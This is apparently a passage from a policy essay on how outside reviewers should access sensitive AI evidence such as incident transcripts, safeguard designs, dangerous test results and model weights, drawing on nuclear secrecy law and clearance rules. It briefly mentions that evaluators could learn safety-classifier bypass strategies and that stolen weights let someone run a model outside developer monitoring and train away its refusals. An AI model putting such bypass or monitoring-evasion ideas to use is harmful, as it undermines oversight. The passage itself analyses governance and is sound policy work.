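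Incident transcripts are harder to divide because reviewers need to search them in bulk. During their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood noticed gaps in the data that they might have missed if the company had shown them only selected extracts. A reviewer should therefore be able to work through the complete set on a monitored computer. The background check could lapse after the developer fixed the flaw, unless other models were still vulnerable.

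Of the evidence reviewers might see, safeguard designs have the closest match in nuclear law. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators who can retrain a model and use its safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests or answers) could learn bypass strategies that would help an attacker. Stricter secrecy makes sense if the same strategy would work on several companies' models. But too much secrecy can protect a bad design, because fewer people can look for its faults. Once developers have fixed a weakness, they should have to justify keeping it from the public.

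The verdict of a weapons-related test needs much less protection than the model's step-by-step answers. Access to nuclear details may require a clearance under the rules on Restricted Data. Biology has no equivalent category, so a private company's biology test results will usually be unclassified even if they are very dangerous.

Congress has restricted unclassified weapons information before. Section 2168 of title 42 lets the energy secretary ban unauthorized dissemination of some nuclear weapons details that the government has declassified, if their release would significantly increase the likelihood that someone illegally makes a nuclear weapon. A similar rule for biological test results would let specialists without clearances keep reviewing them. Looser rules might be enough if the model's answers only repeated well-known textbooks, but a new and workable method would justify stricter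 ones.

Model weights need technical protection most of all. Someone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Reviewers can avoid this risk by using controlled interfaces, which, as Charnock and colleagues explain, can let them examine or adjust parts of a model without receiving its parameters. An uncleared reviewer using such an interface is probably a smaller risk than a cleared one with the weights on a laptop. The few people who administer the underlying systems should still be checked for foreign ties. Weights that a developer has already published need no protection.

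The best argument for stricter sorting overall is that a spy who read many ordinary transcripts and internal messages might reconstruct a training method that appeared in none of them. The evidence METR examined in October, about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research, could be especially useful to a rival state as well as to a rival company. Checking for foreign ties could be reasonable for reviewers who see that much material, even if each file by itself would need only a confidentiality duty.

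Requiring clearances for all outside reviewers would be harder to justify. Mitch and colleagues note that AI research relies heavily on foreign-born researchers, whom a clearance requirement might exclude, and that the agency that investigates applicants already has a substantial backlog. The requirement would also make review less independent, because an agency could keep a critic from reading an incident transcript by declining to sponsor her for a clearance.
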